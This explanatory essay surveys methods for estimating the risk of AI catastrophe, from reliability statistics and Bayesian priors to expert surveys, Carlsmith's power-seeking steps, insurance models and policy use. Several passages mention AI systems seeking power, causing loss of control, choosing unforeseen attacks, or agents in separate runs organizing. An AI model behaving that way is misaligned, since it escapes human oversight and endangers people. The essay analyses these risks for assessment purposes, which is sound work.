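A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and a 90% chance of running for another 111. To be 99% sure that it will run for one more year without a failure, engineers would need to have seen it run for 99 years without one. Aviation rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is a sensible target, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in 30 years. But engineers would have to test a system for a billion hours, or 114,000 years, without a failure to have even odds that it would run for another billion without one.

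One convenient way to include knowledge from before the test is to add b hours to t0, as if the system had already run that long without failing. To claim even odds of a million more hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test, an engineer needs a b of 999,000, which means believing almost the whole claim before the test began.

That belief might come from the developer's past products. If every product has the same unknown chance of success, and all values of that chance seem equally plausible at first, then after n successes in a row the next product has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of failing. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

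ChatGPT has been public for almost four years. By the formula above, four years without an AI catastrophe support only an even chance of another four without one. Most people would put the chance much higher, but they must be relying on something other than the record.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument and thought it still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulation and the program that checks its results. Littlewood and Strigini also said that some readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, below which no claim is credible. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

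### Assuming the worst prior

A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which assessors can rarely justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then use the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic estimate.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example with self-driving cars. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a new type of car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least that safe. If engineers are already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than that, the distance falls to 69 million miles.

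The engineers didn't specify how the other 10% of the probability is distributed, so the method puts it on a death rate barely above the target, where unsafe cars are hardest to detect. The odds that the cars are safe start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(n × 1.08 × 10^−8), which reaches 19/9 at 69 million miles. If the engineers were only 50% confident initially, the cars would need about 273 million miles without a death, so nearly all of the reduction in required miles comes from the prior.

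Some systems might have no dangerous faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, describe how to combine confidence in that possibility with a clean record. Let θ be the probability that the system can never fail. The worst prior puts the rest of the probability on a single failure rate, high enough to threaten the future but low enough to have produced a clean record. For a future as long as the past, the lowest possible chance of no failure works out to

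2√θ/(1 + √θ)

This is 97% if θ is 90%, 83% if θ is 50% and 18% if θ is 1%. If θ is zero, the method gives no guarantee, however long the record is. For an AI developer, θ could be the probability that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. The developer can make a strong case that a weak model lacks this ability, but has to make the case again for each more capable model.

The method is conservative only within its assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another, and that small departures from independence between tests can matter a lot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if tests may be correlated, a longer clean record can eventually reduce confidence, unless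 there is some chance that the system has no faults. This is because an engineer would also see a very long run of successes if the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

Bishop and colleagues recommend using these calculations to expand a fleet gradually. The developer works out how far the cars can drive before the chance of an accident passes an agreed limit, and updates that distance as safe miles accumulate. If the distance is 10 million miles and each car drives 10,000 miles a year, 1,000 cars would cover it in a year and 4,000 cars in three months. A chatbot can reach millions of people within days of release, which leaves its developer little time to learn from the early users.

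### Borrowing a rate from other events

AI has no record of catastrophe, but forecasters can try to estimate the risk from a set of comparable past events, called a reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 review by Freitas-Groff, collects such classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. The table gives the review's results for a 50-year period.

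| Reference class | What he measured | Weighted average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species that go extinct | 6.69% | 67% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 3.94% | 6.33% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% | 58.5% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0.10% |
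| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |

Freitas-Groff gets a chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and it contains at least one mistake. The geometric mean he reports for AI systems so far, 0.139%, is higher than any of the values averaged.

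History contributes little to the estimate from inventions. No invention has caused human extinction, so the result depends on the prior and the number of inventions on the list. With his prior, n harmless inventions give the next one a chance of 0.5/(n + 1). A list of seven threatening inventions gives 6.25%, and a list of 81 gives 0.61%, about a tenth as much, without any new evidence about AI.

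Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can keep proposing classes that favor its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must accept to reach a high or low number. For example, someone whose estimate is above 5% is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. This is a good use of reference classes, but explaining why people disagree doesn't settle which estimate is right.

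### Asking experts

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median rose to 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap still suggests that a question's wording affects the answers about as much as its subject does.

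*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a tournament that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments but moved only slightly closer together.

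The superforecasters' and experts' records on shorter-term questions don't strongly favour either group. In 2022 the superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But someone who predicts the pace of AI progress well can still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

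Catastrophe forecasts also take a long time to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many independent catastrophes a 3% chance, and another gives each a 0.38% chance. If none of them happens, the results favour the lower forecasts by 20 to 1 only after about 112 catastrophes have been forecast and scored. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody would be left to record the outcome that favours the higher forecast.

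### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can make their reasoning easier to inspect by splitting a catastrophe into steps, as Rasmussen's team did with event trees for reactors. The best-known example for AI is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability that each of six steps would happen by 2070, given that the earlier ones had.

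| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans and acts with advanced skills | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

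The product is about 5%. It would fall to 1.8% if each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points lower, and rise to 12% if each were ten points higher. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

A reactor analyst can look up how often pumps fail, but every number in Carlsmith's table is a judgement. Splitting the problem into steps can also bias the answer. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of only 11%, and people who consider one step at a time may forget how much more likely each step becomes once the earlier ones have happened. A chain of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe, and each further route adds to the total.

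Models of misuse are easier to connect to data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Experts were asked how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Suppose ten groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $50 million in damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the expected loss rises to $506 million a year. Analysts can check such a model against ordinary attacks, which are common, but not against an attack larger than any so far.

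### Speculation and underwriting

People have to think of a catastrophe before they can split it into steps or ask experts about it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, treat this as the central problem in estimating AI risk. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They propose paying people to imagine catastrophes systematically, so that fewer come as a surprise.

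They borrow their model of losses from insurance. Catastrophes of a given kind strike at random at an average rate of λ a year, and the nth one causes a loss Z_n. If N(t) is the number that strike in t years, the total loss is

X(t) = Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_N(t)

This is called a compound Poisson process. If the losses have a mean of ξ and a standard deviation of σ, the yearly loss has a mean of λξ and a variance of λ(σ² + ξ²). For a catastrophe that happens once in 200 years on average and has a mean cost of $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If σ is also $40 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is $4 billion, 20 times the expected loss.

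An agency writes a detailed account of one imagined catastrophe and sends it to underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate λ and ξ. The agency adds the result to the estimates for observed and previously imagined catastrophes, publishes the account and the new total, and then repeats the process with another catastrophe.

Carpenter and colleagues take this idea from an exercise the US Treasury already runs for terrorism insurance. In one of its scenarios, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning. Insurers have to report what they would lose on property, business interruption and injured workers. They don't have to estimate the attack's probability, which is harder. A bomb at exactly that corner and time has practically no chance of happening, so to estimate a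 probability, underwriters would have to decide which similar attacks the scenario represents. If two scenarios represent overlapping sets of attacks, adding their expected losses counts some attacks twice.

The writers and the underwriters work separately so that nobody assigns λ to their own story. This is sensible because people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. An underwriter can accept that a story is frightening and still give it a very low λ. But the model assumes, and does not show, that underwriters would discount the most extreme stories correctly.

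The paper's main result compares this process with an analyst who does not speculate and notices only a share π_k of the imagined risk of type k. Relative to the process, that analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is off by

Σ (π_k − 1)·λ_k·ξ_k

Since π_k is below 1, the sum is negative. If the underwriters put the imagined catastrophes at $350 million a year and the analyst notices a fifth of that risk, the analyst's estimate is $280 million a year too low.

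But λ and ξ are the underwriters' own estimates. If the true expected loss is $35 million a year, the underwriters have overestimated it by $315 million, while the analyst's $70 million is too high by $35 million. The result shows that speculation raises the estimate, but the higher estimate is better only if the underwriters are reasonably accurate. Carpenter and colleagues discuss overanxious underwriters, but claim that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. Such speculation does improve the list of dangers, but it may not improve the estimate of the total loss.

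The model also requires losses to have a finite mean, and its proofs use a moment-generating function, from which every moment of a distribution can be derived. Power laws do not have one near zero because their higher moments are infinite, so the model excludes tails as heavy as those fitted to wars and reactor accidents. In one formula, the error in the variance also grows as the analyst notices more, when it should shrink, as it does in a later lemma.

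Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real attacks tend to cluster after someone discovers a new method, but the model assumes they occur independently. Published stories could give attackers ideas, and a misaligned AI system might choose a form of attack that nobody has written about. The method gives no estimate for catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and a long list of imagined ones could make officials too confident that little is missing.

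The paper contains no data or worked estimates, so the proposal is untested. One test would be to give writers only information that was public in early 2026 and see whether they describe anything like the attack on Hugging Face. The idea seems most useful for finding dangers and cheap ways to prevent them, neither of which requires an accurate total.

### When the argument is wrong

All of these methods can produce a very small probability, and a small probability is especially vulnerable to a mistake in the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) made this point in *Probing the Improbable*, using the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their main example. If an argument concludes that a disaster X has a certain probability, the full probability is

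P(X) = P(X, given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X, given a flawed one) × P(flawed)

Suppose the estimated risk is 10^−9, but the argument behind that estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If the risk is 10^−3 when the argument is flawed, the total risk is about 10^−9 + 10^−6, or one in a million, which is 1,000 times the original estimate. If a refined argument lowered the estimate to 10^−12 but was just as likely to be flawed, the total would still be about one in a million. The total would fall much further only if the chance of a flaw, or the risk given a flaw, were lower.

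Expert calculations sometimes contain serious flaws. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. Grilo's preferred estimate of the yearly chance that war causes human extinction, 9 in a trillion, could also be flawed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his choice of data was wrong and that the true risk is the 0.012% he got from a longer list of years, the overall risk is about 13,000 times his preferred estimate.

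High risk estimates are much less sensitive than low ones to the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. If an argument for a 10% risk has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 0.1% in that case, the overall risk is still about 5%.

The weak point of the calculation is the risk given a flawed argument, which also has to be based on evidence. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that even if engineers knew a proof of a program was wrong, they would not know whether the program failed often or hardly ever. In the example, a risk of 10^−6 given a flaw would bring the total down to 2 in a billion. If nobody can rule out that a flawed argument means certain disaster, the total could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

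A second argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first argument's. Two such arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would both be flawed in only 1 in a million cases. But Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and experts on AI risk may similarly make the same mistakes.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues likewise hold that engineers can rarely make a safety claim with certainty. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in their 2011 article that the main change they would make to their original paper was to emphasize such doubts more.

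### Whether policy should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a credible probability has to come from past cases, a well-tested theory or forecasters with demonstrated skill. Asteroid forecasts draw on past impacts and physics, but extinction from AI has no suitable past cases or well-tested theory, and nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting events that have never happened. They add that a government needs to justify restrictions to citizens who reasonably disagree, and that a guess expressed as a precise number is not enough to justify them.

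One reply is that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on one, like the town that builds a wall without estimating the flood. Littlewood and Strigini had answered a similar objection from engineers who opposed probabilities for software faults and wanted better safety practices instead. They replied that nobody can argue that one practice is better than another without some claim about how often accidents would follow. They also count it as a benefit if the calculation shows little ground for confidence.

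How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. If it costs $100 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both pass that test, although one is eight times the other. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, the threshold is 1%, and the two groups disagree. (These figures treat the forecasts as if they were about this disaster, and ignore aversion to risk.)

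Narayanan and Kapoor accept policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which is close to robust planning. Their criticism is stronger against expensive or intrusive measures that depend on one number in the range than against cheap precautions. But their standard can be too strict, because OpenAI could have justified pausing its test in June 2026 without a credible probability estimate.

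### What insurers, regulators and developers do

Insurers have to price risk, and many have responded to AI by covering less of the harm it might cause. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered general liability clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators to approve exclusions of their own.

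They worry most that many customers could lose money at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will nearly always be below $20 million. If all the firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected total is still $10 million, but it comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion.

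Insurers do sell cover for AI failures where they can measure performance. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell policies, developed by the company Armilla, that pay for some losses from chatbot errors if the chatbot performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The policies limit payouts, so their prices reflect the risk of common failures, and, as with reactor insurance, someone else must bear catastrophic losses above the limit.

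Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from severe risks. These include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Companies first write scenarios for these risks, then give their estimates as numbers, in a matrix or in words such as "moderate". A company can therefore comply with a rating as vague as Anthropic's "very low".

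The code relies more on capability for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Companies must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add probability estimates. This resembles the if-then commitments that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, set out in 2024. Under these commitments, if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop. Anthropic acted on a rule of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model gave significant help with such weapons.

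Developers can get a result from a capability test in weeks without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe, though the test's threshold still reflects a judgement about risk. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if there were also stronger safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA. Most experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out.

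Those experts were therefore wrong about the date, but a rule tied to the test would still have taken effect on time. The 1.5% remains a guess, but a developer could act on the rule even if the true figure were several times lower. However, the rule only works if someone has thought of the danger and written a test for it. Before July 2026, OpenAI had no test for whether agents in separate runs would organize.
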